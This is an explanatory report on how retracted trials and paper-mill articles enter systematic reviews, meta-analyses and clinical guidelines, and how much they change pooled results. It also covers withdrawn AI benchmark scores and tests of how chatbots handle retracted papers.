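# Retracted studies in systematic reviews, and withdrawn benchmark results in AI evaluation surveys

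## What do retraction, meta-analysis and benchmark evaluation mean?

Evidence synthesis is any work that combines the results of many primary studies, by statistics or in prose. Medicine relies on it heavily because a single drug trial is often too small to settle whether the drug works. Researchers gather every trial they can find, judge how reliable each one is, and combine the results. Panels that write treatment guidelines start from the combined result. Sometimes a journal retracts one of the trials, which means it gives formal public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. By then, a review may already have used it. A synthesis that uses at least one retracted study is a contaminated review, whether or not its conclusion would change without that study.

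AI also has syntheses, in the form of surveys, dashboards and indices that collect models' scores on standard tests. Companies and policymakers use them to judge what the models can do and how safe they are. Those scores are sometimes invalidated too, for example when a developer withdraws one or someone finds that the test's answer key was wrong.

### Systematic reviews and pooled estimates

A systematic review is an evidence synthesis in which researchers search for, select and appraise studies by a stated method. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a 27-item checklist of what they should report. The items include every database searched, the date of the last search, the rules for including and excluding studies, and how the researchers assessed the risk of bias in each study (the risk that its design or conduct skewed the result). The search date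 matters because a paper that had not been retracted by then may be retracted later.

Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, which *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) defines as the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies. The text is a chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces reviews of health care. Reviewers first express each study's result in the same form, as one number for the size of the effect. They then take a weighted average of those numbers, called the pooled estimate. They use weights because a simple average would count a trial of forty patients as heavily as a trial of four thousand. Reviewers also can't treat all the patients as if they had taken part in one big trial, because that breaks the randomisation (Cochrane training slides, *Introduction to meta-analysis*)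 and gives the wrong answer.

The usual choice of weights is the inverse-variance method:

**pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) ÷ sum of weights, where weight = 1 ÷ variance**

A study's variance is the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance alone might have moved the study's estimate from the true value. Larger trials generally have smaller standard errors, so they get more weight, and halving the standard error quadruples the weight. In this simplest, fixed-effect form, reviewers usually assume that every study estimates the same underlying effect. A random-effects meta-analysis lets the true effect differ from study to study. It adds the variation between studies to each study's own variance, which makes the weights more equal.

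In medicine the effect is often a risk ratio, which is the risk of an event in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference, 3 means the event is three times as likely with treatment, and 0.25 means it is a quarter as likely (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*). The ratio doesn't show how common the event is without treatment, so 0.75 could describe a fall from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. Reviewers pool ratios on a logarithmic scale so that a halving and a doubling cancel out to 1, whereas the plain average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25.

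Every estimate should come with a measure of its uncertainty, typically a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. More precisely, if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect, provided their assumptions held. BCcampus' open textbook *Fundamental Statistics* warns that this does not mean any one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect.

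By convention, a result is statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05 or its 95% interval excludes "no effect". The P value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the treatment had no effect. Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* advises one of its review groups to avoid the phrase, since authors tend to turn it into a yes-or-no verdict on whether a treatment works. The phrase is still hard to avoid in this report, because studies of retraction often count how many results gain or lose significance when the retracted trials are removed.

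Suppose, for example, that three trials compare a drug with a placebo and count deaths. Trial A reports a risk ratio of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20 on the log scale, so its weight is 1 ÷ 0.20², or 25. Trials B and C report risk ratios of 0.95 and 1.05, each with a standard error of 0.25 and a weight of 16. The fixed-effect pooled risk ratio is 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.96, so the drug appears to save lives and the result is statistically significant. If a journal then retracts trial A, the pooled risk ratio for the other two trials is 1.00, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.41, and the synthesis no longer shows a benefit. Repeating a synthesis with one study removed is called a leave-one-out analysis.

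The formula uses only each trial's estimate and standard error, so an invented trial gets the same weight as a real one with the same standard error. If the invented trial reports a large enough sample, it can dominate the average.

### Notices after publication

Retraction is the strongest notice a journal can publish about a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, describes it as a way to alert readers to articles with content so flawed that nobody can rely on the findings. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), adopts that description. The flaw may come from misconduct or an honest mistake, so a retraction is not in itself a finding of fraud.

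Ideally the paper's authors write the retraction. If they are unwilling or unable, *Scientific Misconduct*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), allows other responsible people or the editor alone to write it. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,330 retracted randomised trials, journals had initiated 85.0% of the retractions and the trials' authors only 9.2%. The retracted paper normally stays online under a clear label. Publishers remove the text only in unusual cases, such as a court order or a danger to public health.

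An expression of concern is a warning, typically from an editor, that a paper may have serious problems. COPE's 2025 guidance recommends one when the concerns are credible but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when resolving the concerns will take several months. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, the process may end with no change to the paper, with a correction or retraction, or with the concerns unresolved. The notice can also be permanent. A reviewer must then decide how to treat a study that has been neither declared unreliable nor cleared.

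A correction fixes factual errors that do not change a paper's conclusions. The journal publishes the correction and, under ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, should also post a new version of the article, list the changes and archive the old versions. If an honest error changes the main result but the underlying science appears sound, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected version.

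Author withdrawal applies mostly to preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. Much AI research appears first, and sometimes only, as preprints. On the preprint server arXiv, authors cannot delete a paper once it is public. According to the help page *Withdrawing an article*, they can instead add a new version that contains only a statement that the paper has been withdrawn, by whom and why. The earlier versions stay readable under a banner. For smaller faults, authors post a revised version, and the old ones remain public, according to another arXiv help page, *To replace an article*. The biology server bioRxiv marks withdrawn papers more heavily. Both its staff and its authors can withdraw a paper. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) describes a "Withdrawn" watermark on the PDF of every earlier version, which would still appear in a copy downloaded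 afterwards.

The terms "retraction" and "withdrawal" are not used consistently. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* notes that the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the main index of medical papers, files a journal notice as a retraction even if the journal has headed it "withdrawal". Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) presented their collection of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv as a dataset for studying retraction. The events are similar, but a journal can retract a paper over its authors' objections, whereas an author's withdrawal depends on the author's willingness to admit the fault.

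Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* also lists, among COPE's grounds for retraction, that a paper contains a meta-analysis or systematic review whose conclusions rely on corrected or retracted content. In principle, then, the retraction of a trial can lead to the retraction of a review that relies on it.

### Benchmarks, scores and the works that combine them

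An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents particular tasks or abilities and gives researchers a common way to compare models. A typical example is SWE-bench, a programming test whose tasks are real problem reports from open-source software projects. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, and a grader then runs the project's own tests to decide whether it succeeded. Other benchmarks grade against an answer key, or use a human judge or a second AI model.

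Additional software, usually called a harness or scaffold, connects the model to the tasks. It presents each task, gives the model tools such as a command line, and limits how long or how often the model may try. The same model can get different scores under different harnesses, so a score measures the whole setup, not just the model. The score is commonly the percentage of tasks solved, and a leaderboard ranks models by it. A fault in any part of the setup, from the answer key to the harness, can make the score wrong.

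In AI, the primary study is an evaluation run or the report of one. An AI evaluation synthesis combines results from several runs or reports and can take three forms.

The first is the prose survey, in which authors read a body of work and describe what it shows overall. In one such survey, Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks. They started from well-cited papers and followed the references and citations rather than searching databases by keyword, and they accepted preprints as well as published articles. A survey like this has no pooled estimate to recalculate, so if one of its sources proves unreliable, somebody has to reread the text and decide which sentences are still supported.

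Dashboards and tables of scores list each model's score on each benchmark and leave most of the combining to the reader. A faulty score affects only its own cell and perhaps a ranking, so the maintainer can delete it without changing the other scores. But deleting it doesn't correct the conclusions readers have already drawn.

In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a meta-analysis is a statistical index that combines many scores into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale of general capability by fitting an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own runs, and others from independent leaderboards, benchmark makers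 or model developers' reports. Because all the data are fitted together, new results can slightly shift the value of a model whose own scores have not changed. Removing a bad result should have the same kind of effect. A single faulty benchmark could shift the estimates for many models at once, whereas the trials in a meta-analysis all estimate one treatment effect.

### Contaminated, invalid, withdrawn, deprecated

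Xu and colleagues use "contamination" for evidence syntheses that include retracted trials, but in machine learning the word usually means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. "Training-data leakage" is a clearer name for this second problem, and using it lets "contaminated" refer only to syntheses.

An invalid result is a score that does not measure what it is said to measure. It is invalid from the start, whether or not anyone has noticed. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) cites an audit of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, which found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. A virology score from that version partly measures agreement with a faulty answer key, even if every company that reported one stands by it. A withdrawn result is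 one that its authors, publisher or host have publicly taken back. Most withdrawn results are presumably also invalid, but a publisher can withdraw a sound paper for legal reasons.

A benchmark is deprecated when its makers or main users say people should no longer use it. The grounds that San Joaquin and colleagues propose include leakage, labelling errors and saturation. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, though every score may be correct. They also allow for partial deprecation, which repairs or drops the faulty items and keeps the rest. Because some benchmarks are no longer maintained, they would let government agencies or industry panels issue the deprecation notice.

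San Joaquin and colleagues want benchmark deprecation notices to work like retraction notices in journals. But a retraction concerns a result already in print, while deprecation, as they define it, tells people what to avoid when testing current and future models. Readers of older tables get no guidance on the old scores unless the notice also explains how to read them, which San Joaquin and colleagues recommend. AI has one advantage over medicine, because evaluators can run a repaired benchmark on the same models fairly cheaply, while clinical trials are expensive to rerun.

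In medicine, formal retraction notices often fail to reach the people who need them. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2024) reports strong evidence that review authors may not know that a study they use has been retracted. The retraction may come while the review is in preparation or in press, or the problem may surface only after the review is published. Xu and colleagues found that removing retracted trials changed the statistical significance of 16.0% of the affected meta-analyses. Much of AI evaluation has no editor to issue a retraction notice. In both fields, the question is whether the people responsible for a synthesis find out when a source fails, and whether they then change the synthesis.

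## How do retracted studies get into systematic reviews and stay there?

Most retracted studies in systematic reviews were retracted only after the reviewers had found them. In the other cases, the reviewers missed an existing retraction notice. Paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship, have increased the number of such studies, and reviewers can now also get them from AI assistants. Published reviews that include retracted studies are rarely corrected.

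### Retraction after the review appears

Reviewers can exclude a study for being retracted only after the journal has retracted it, and journals are slow. In Xu and colleagues' cohort of 1,330 retracted trials, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials were retracted after more than 89.8 months, about seven and a half years. Anyone who reviewed the subject in the meantime would have found what looked like an ordinary trial. The real delay is probably longer, because the cohort can't include trials that journals have yet to retract.

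Even a specific complaint doesn't bring a quick answer. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a median of 22.1 months passes between a complaint and the journal's first correction. In 2019, a group of researchers sent journals their concerns about 172 papers, including irregular data and results that did not match the study design. Where editors acted, their notices came an average of five years after publication, according to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. (Retraction Watch is a news site that also built the main database of retractions.)

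Xu and colleagues found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of their retracted trials. Of these, 61.7% came out before any of those trials had been retracted, and 324 (38.3%) came out after at least one had. Graña Possamai and colleagues (2025) looked only at the 25 leading general medical journals and found 50 contaminated reviews. Of those, 74% had appeared before the retraction, according to a summary by CRESS, the French research centre where some of them work.

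A third count, *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022), traced 360 reviews and guidelines that cited any of 98 retracted trials. Of the 235 that used the trial as evidence, 149 (63%) predated the retraction, which is close to the figure from Xu and colleagues. The share among all 360 was lower, at 56%, but many of those mentioned the trial only in passing.

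Even if reviewers had checked every study on the day their review came out, roughly three-fifths to three-quarters of the contaminated reviews would still have included a study that was later retracted. Updating a review can remove only the studies retracted by then. Xu and colleagues found Cochrane reviews that had been updated to remove retracted trials, but journals later retracted more of the trials that remained.

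### Retractions that reviewers miss

A retraction may come while a review is in press, so a review that cites a retracted study is not always careless. In *What difference might retractions make?*, Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021) therefore counted a citation as avoidable only if the retraction was at least a year old when the meta-analysis appeared. They examined 229 meta-analyses from 2013 to 2016 that cited a retracted study somewhere in the text, and the citation was avoidable in 156 of them (68%).

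Of those 156 meta-analyses, 74 cited the retracted study only as background, mostly with approval and without mentioning the retraction. The other 82 had considered it for pooling. Thirty-three pooled it, and another seven appear to have done so, but their authors had not published the data and did not answer a request for it. Twenty-one left it out for reasons unrelated to the retraction. Only the remaining 21 (13% of the 156) excluded it because of the retraction. The paper's abstract also gives 34%, which is those 21 as a share of the 61 meta-analyses that had otherwise selected the study for pooling.

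Kataoka and colleagues found much the same with randomised trials. Eighty-six reviews and guidelines used a trial as evidence after its retraction, and 77 of them gave no warning. The median gap between the trial's retraction and the review or guideline's publication was 871 days, so most authors had more than two years to notice.

One reason reviewers miss even old retraction notices is that the journal labels only its own copy of the paper. Other copies remain in repositories, on authors' websites and on reviewers' computers, and a PDF downloaded before the retraction does not show that the paper was retracted. A reviewer who works from such a copy may never open the journal's page again.

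The databases that reviewers search should show a retraction next to the record, but they don't always do so in time. Kataoka and colleagues warn that PubMed, the main free index of medical papers, can take a long time to show a retraction, and that some notices are hard to find even on the journal's own site. Reference-management software adds a further delay, because reviewers usually export their search results into a library file and work from it for months. Unless the software checks for retractions, the file won't show any that were issued after the export.

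Better labels might not solve the problem, though. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, an open index of research. The index flagged 392 as retracted, yet 212 of the 397 (53%) had been cited in work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations may predate the flags. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper had 637 of the 2,210.

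Evidence on whether retraction reduces citations is mixed. Kataoka and colleagues mention a time-series analysis in which citations of randomised trials fell after retraction, but Retraction Watch reports that editors' notices made no difference to citation rates for the 172 papers flagged in 2019. A citation is also weaker evidence of harm than use in a synthesis, because some citations only provide background, as 74 did in Fanelli and colleagues' sample.

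The meta-analyses that excluded a retracted study appeared in journals with a higher average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) than those that pooled one. This fits the high share of "innocent" cases in the leading medical journals, where editors or peer reviewers may catch more of the old retractions. Neither study tested that explanation.

### Paper mills

Like other retracted studies, paper-mill articles enter reviews either before the retraction notice or despite it, but a mill can produce them in bulk. Of the retracted trials in Xu and colleagues' cohort, 172 (12.9%) came from paper mills, and all 172 were published in 2011 or later.

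In *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, Tang and Cai (2025) matched 10,409 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills against the reference lists of 200,000 life-science systematic reviews published from 2013 to 2024. After removing database errors, they found 512 reviews that cited at least one of these papers. They read the 512 reviews in full and found that 299, or 0.15% of the 200,000, used a paper-mill paper as evidence, either in a meta-analysis or in support of the results.

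Of the 299 contaminated reviews, 85.6% used a single paper-mill article, though one used 13. Tang and Cai found no contaminated reviews from 2013 or 2014, one from 2015 and 105 from 2023. The number fell to 65 in 2024, possibly because journals have had less time to identify the fake articles that recent reviews relied on. Of the 385 citations to paper-mill articles in these reviews, 124 (32.2%) came after the article was retracted, including 13 that came more than 500 days later.

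The 0.15% is best read as a minimum. It includes only papers that a journal had retracted and that the database had linked to a mill, so it leaves out undetected fakes. Tang and Cai also counted a review with one fake among forty studies the same as a review that relied mostly on fakes, and they did not test whether the paper-mill articles changed any review's conclusions.

### AI assistants that summarise literature

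Researchers increasingly use chatbots to find and summarise papers. A chatbot can pass on a retracted finding because its language model learned the claim in training, or because it found the paper through a web search and did not mention the retraction.

Training data contain retracted papers. In October 2026 Gracia matched the titles and years of 38,422 retracted papers against peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. He estimated that it contained about 12,229 of them, around one in three. The share was 48% for health and biology. For 79% of a checked sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The matching failed its first accuracy check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but a larger check found 145 of 150 correct. A single AI model did all the readings, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. He does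 not show that models' answers come from the collections he examined.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of 217 widely publicised papers from their titles and abstracts, 30 times each. Most of the papers had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or were subject to some other concern. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. It answered yes, or something close to yes, two-thirds of the time. Some of those claims may be true even though the papers are unsound, but other researchers had shown at least one to be false more than a decade earlier.

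GPT-4o mini might have had information about the retractions but left it out of its answers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three other models directly whether 161 of the papers had been retracted. All three can be downloaded by anyone and run offline. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the retracted papers as not retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. When a model correctly identified a retraction, it usually got the details wrong.

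This failure may be partly due to the wording of the question, which asked for an answer based on the title and abstract. Many models replied that the text provided showed no sign of a retraction. In the same experiment, when given the full texts of papers in good standing, the models wrongly declared a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers.

Chatbots with web access can look a paper up, but they don't do it reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five very recent retractions. For each article, they asked the tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

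Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article in its overview or list without a warning in 2 of the 15 cases. SciSpace, a tool sold for research, did so in 8, and the other seven tools fell in between. ChatGPT 5 did best overall, with all five answers right for 8 of the articles. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that such tools rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update with new retractions.

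The phrasing of a question makes a large difference to how often a chatbot uses retracted papers. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, built one question from the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, in the form "Which study concludes that...?" ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and recognised a retraction in 46. Grok 3 used retracted papers in 69 and recognised 32. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. These questions came close to asking for the retracted paper, so the counts are weak evidence of how often one would turn up in an ordinary search. In a smaller test with 21 retracted papers on medical imaging, described in a news report in the AI Incident Database, GPT-4o's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

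A careful author might instead paste a finished reference list into a chatbot and ask which papers to remove. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested this with 21 chatbots. Their list of 132 papers included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by the other J. Boldts. Boldt's reputation seems to have partly influenced their answers.

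One experiment suggests that the models mainly lack information about which version of a text is current. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and legal corrections aren't retracted trials, but a retraction flag on each paper might help in the same way.

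The chatbots in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. None of the tests tracked a retracted study from a chatbot's answer into a published review, so they don't show how many reviews include retracted studies because of chatbots.

### Why contaminated reviews stay uncorrected

To correct a published review, someone has to notice the retraction, redo the analysis without the study and get the journal to publish the result. Kataoka and colleagues looked for corrections on the web pages of the reviews and guidelines in their sample. They found none for the 77 that had used an already retracted trial without a warning. Among those published before the retraction, they found corrections to 6 of 130 reviews and 2 of 18 guidelines. The median time from retraction to correction was 962.5 days, more than two and a half years.

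Part of the problem is that nobody is responsible for passing on news of a retraction. Kataoka and colleagues point out that COPE, in its guidance at the time, asked editors to make a retraction visible to anyone who searched for the paper, but not to notify other journals whose articles relied on it. Xu and colleagues conclude that, once a review is published, checking for retractions is left to its readers or whoever updates it.

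In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether telling authors about retractions helps. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited, as evidence, any of 27 retracted osteoporosis and neurology trials by one research group without acknowledging the retractions. Two researchers independently judged how removing the retracted trials would affect each one. They expected the findings of 45 (51%) to change, 39 of them substantially.

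Journals had already corrected two of the 88, so in the autumn of 2020 the team sent emails about the other 86, giving details of the retracted trials and sending up to three messages if nobody replied. Their trial randomised whether they wrote to the contact author alone or also to the journal's editor. For publications with several authors, it also randomised whether they wrote to one author or up to three.

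| What the team varied | Replies | Effect on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three authors, against the contact author alone | 62% against 40% | None found |
| Journal editor included, against not included | 52% against 48% | None found |

The team received replies about 44 of the 86 publications. A year after the emails, journals had corrected only nine publications. Authors were no more likely to act when the retracted trials substantially affected their findings than when the trials had little or no effect.

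According to The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest* (2023), 80% of the authors who replied said they were unsure how to proceed, which may partly explain why there were so few corrections. Every publication's contact author got at least an email, so the trial had no uncontacted group to show how many corrections would have happened anyway. But there were at most nine corrections, so the emails cannot have achieved much. Avenell and colleagues suggest that journals should instead mark any publication that cites a retracted trial and leave the mark in place until the authors have resolved the concern.

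### From reviews into guidelines

Clinicians are more likely to act on a guideline than on a single review, so the effect of contaminated reviews on patients depends on how widely guidelines use them. Xu and colleagues searched for guideline documents that had used evidence from only the worst cases, 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of an effect and largely changed the implied conclusion. They found 157 documents, including 89 clinical practice guidelines and 42 consensus statements. National, regional or global academic associations had produced 86% of the 157.

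The paper sums this up as a chain in which one retracted trial contaminates about three reviews, and each of those reviews contaminates about three guidelines. Its own counts give smaller numbers:

- The 847 contaminated reviews come to 2.7 for each of the 312 retracted trials that reviewers had pooled. The other 1,018 trials did not enter any of these reviews, and over all 1,330 the figure is 0.6.
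- The 157 guideline documents come to 2.3 for each of the 68 reviews, although one passage of the paper puts it at "at least three".

Both ratios could be somewhat too low, because a review that pools two retracted trials, or a guideline that draws on two contaminated reviews, counts only once. Multiplying the ratios does not show that a typical retracted trial ends up in six guidelines, because most retracted trials were never pooled and the 68 reviews are the most seriously affected 8% of the 847. But Xu and colleagues did not look for guidelines that used the remaining reviews, and their search could miss guidelines that relied on a retracted trial directly or were not in English.

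A guideline can also cite a contaminated review without relying on the contaminated part. One of the 68 is a 2006 review by Carlisle and colleagues of drugs against nausea after surgery. It pooled eight trials comparing droperidol with placebo to see whether the drug causes dizziness. Journals have retracted all eight, so the review has no evidence left on that question. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery nevertheless described the safety of such drugs as well established and pointed to "valid meta-analyses". But it did not use the review's comparison of how well two of the drugs prevent nausea, which was also affected.

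Paper-mill articles have reached official documents too. In January 2023, a US federal rule added all types of uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Tang and Cai found that the rule cited one of the heavily contaminated reviews in their sample, which had used at least five paper-mill articles. The citation alone does not show that the decision depended on the review. In August 2026, another team posted an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a scheme for selling authorship. Clinical guidelines, policy documents and patents frequently cite these papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

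## How much do retracted studies change pooled results?

Between 11% and 16% of meta-analyses that include retracted studies gain or lose statistical significance when researchers remove those studies and recalculate. Yet the new estimate nearly always lies inside the old confidence interval. Both can happen in the same meta-analysis, as a small invented example shows. It is harder to say how many of these changes are related to retraction, since removing a sound study can also change a result.

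### How one study moves the average

Suppose reviewers pool several trials of a drug and count deaths. The sound trials together give a log risk ratio of −0.02, with a total weight of 100. One more trial, which a journal later retracts, gives −0.80 with a weight of 25. On the ordinary scale, the sound trials show almost no effect (a risk ratio of 0.98), while in the retracted trial the drug cuts deaths by more than half (0.45). The inverse-variance method combines them like this:

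**(100 × −0.02 + 25 × −0.80) ÷ 125 = −0.176**

With the retracted trial included, the pooled risk ratio is 0.84. The standard error is 1 ÷ √125, or 0.089, so the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to just under 1.00, and the review reports a statistically significant 16% reduction in deaths. Without the retracted trial, the risk ratio is 0.98, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.19, and the reduction is no longer statistically significant.

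The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let R be the pooled result of the other studies and W their total weight, and let r and w be the result and weight of the retracted study. The pooled result of all the studies is (WR + wr) ÷ (W + w). Subtracting R from this leaves w(r − R) ÷ (W + w), which means:

**shift = the retracted study's share of the total weight × its distance from the pooled result of the rest**

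In the example, the share is 25 ÷ 125, or 20%, and the distance is −0.78. Their product is −0.156, which is the gap between −0.02 and −0.176. A tiny trial with an absurd result may therefore do little damage, and so may a large invented trial whose results match those of the other studies. The danger is greatest when a meta-analysis has few studies, because each has a large share, or when it includes several trials by the same fabricator, because their shares add up.

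The rule is exact only for a fixed-effect meta-analysis. In a random-effects meta-analysis, removing a study also changes the estimated variation between studies, and therefore the weight of every remaining study.

Removing a study also affects the confidence interval. Suppose all the trials in the example, including the retracted one, had found the same risk ratio of 0.835. The interval would be 0.70 to 0.995 with the retracted trial and 0.69 to 1.02 without it. The estimate would stay the same, but the result would no longer be statistically significant because there would be less data.

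### Recalculating 3,902 meta-analyses

VITALITY Study I, by Xu and colleagues, is the largest set of recalculations. It identified 847 reviews that had pooled at least one of 1,330 retracted trials. Those reviews contained 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, each comparing two treatments, or a treatment with placebo or usual care. Two groups of trained student volunteers independently copied out the data. Three specialists then reran every meta-analysis with its original data, method and effect measure. They accepted a replication only if the estimate and both ends of its interval came within 0.01 of the published figures, or within 0.03 for all three together.

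They managed this for 3,902 meta-analyses (95.3%) from 807 reviews. Most failures came from reviews that reported their data or methods incompletely or inconsistently. The team then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculation with the same settings.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Estimated share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
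| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 218 | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| Either direction or significance | 866 | 20.6% (18.5–22.8%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 659 | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

The shares are a little lower than simple division would give (392 out of 3,902 is 10.0%) because meta-analyses from the same review, or with the same retracted trial, tend to change together, and the statistical model accounts for this.

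In the median meta-analysis, retracted trials made up one-sixth of the trials. Most meta-analyses contained only one retracted trial, though 14.7% had two or more and the highest number was 37. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses. These have nothing left to recalculate, and Xu and colleagues treated them as a special case of a change in both direction and significance. If the table includes all 205, they could make up most of the 218 in the row for both changes, which would then contain few results that actually reversed. Even then, at least 187 of the changes in direction and 487 of the changes in significance happened in meta-analyses that still had trials left.

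Pooled results changed direction more often in small meta-analyses, as the shift rule predicts. The odds of a change were 2.63 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more (95% interval 1.29 to 5.38). Xu and colleagues left the special cases out of this calculation. Direction also changed more often for harms (11.6% of meta-analyses) than for benefits (8.0%). The team attributes this to harms being rarer, which gives chance more influence on the estimates, and to fewer trials reporting them.

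Pooled results changed by more than 50% in 22.5% of cases for outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as walking distance, and in 11.0% for yes-or-no outcomes, such as death. Part of that gap may arise because change is measured as a percentage. When two treatments barely differ, a trivial shift can double or halve the difference.

The comparison of droperidol and granisetron in Carlisle and colleagues' review of anti-nausea drugs is among the results most affected by retractions. Across all 19 trials, nausea was more likely with droperidol, with a risk ratio of 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77). Removing the retracted trials left three, with a risk ratio of 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). The estimate then favored droperidol, but the interval was wide enough that either drug could be clearly better.

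The shift rule gives a rough estimate of what the 16 retracted trials reported. If both published results came from fixed-effect calculations, the widths of their intervals imply that the retracted trials had about 42% of the weight and a pooled risk ratio of about 2.3, far from 0.94. A random-effects calculation would give somewhat different numbers.

Another of the team's examples went the opposite way, from uncertainty to an apparently clear answer. A 2016 review pooled four trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, and found a difference in walking distance of 126 in the drugs' favour, with an interval from −95 to 346. Without the two retracted trials, the difference was −47, with an interval from −71 to −24. The drugs now appeared to make patients walk less far, though two trials are weak evidence of harm. In a random-effects analysis, unlike a fixed-effect one, removing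 trials can narrow the interval, because a trial that disagrees sharply with the others makes the treatment's effect look more variable, which widens the interval.

### Two more reassuring studies

Graña Possamai and colleagues found 50 reviews in leading medical journals that included retracted studies, and recalculated 166 meta-analyses from those reviews. According to CRESS, 96% of the new estimates fell within the original confidence intervals.

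Fanelli and colleagues recalculated 50 meta-analyses, one from each paper. They divided each original effect by the effect without the retracted study, so 100% meant no difference. The ratio averaged 98.6%, with an interval from 91.7% to 106%, and they judged the overall harm to scientific knowledge to be modest.

| Study | Meta-analyses recalculated | New estimate inside old interval | Significance changed | Size changed by half or more |
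|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 3,902 | Not reported | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Graña Possamai and colleagues | 166 | 96% | 11% | 19% |
| Fanelli and colleagues | 50 | 96% | Not reported | Not reported |

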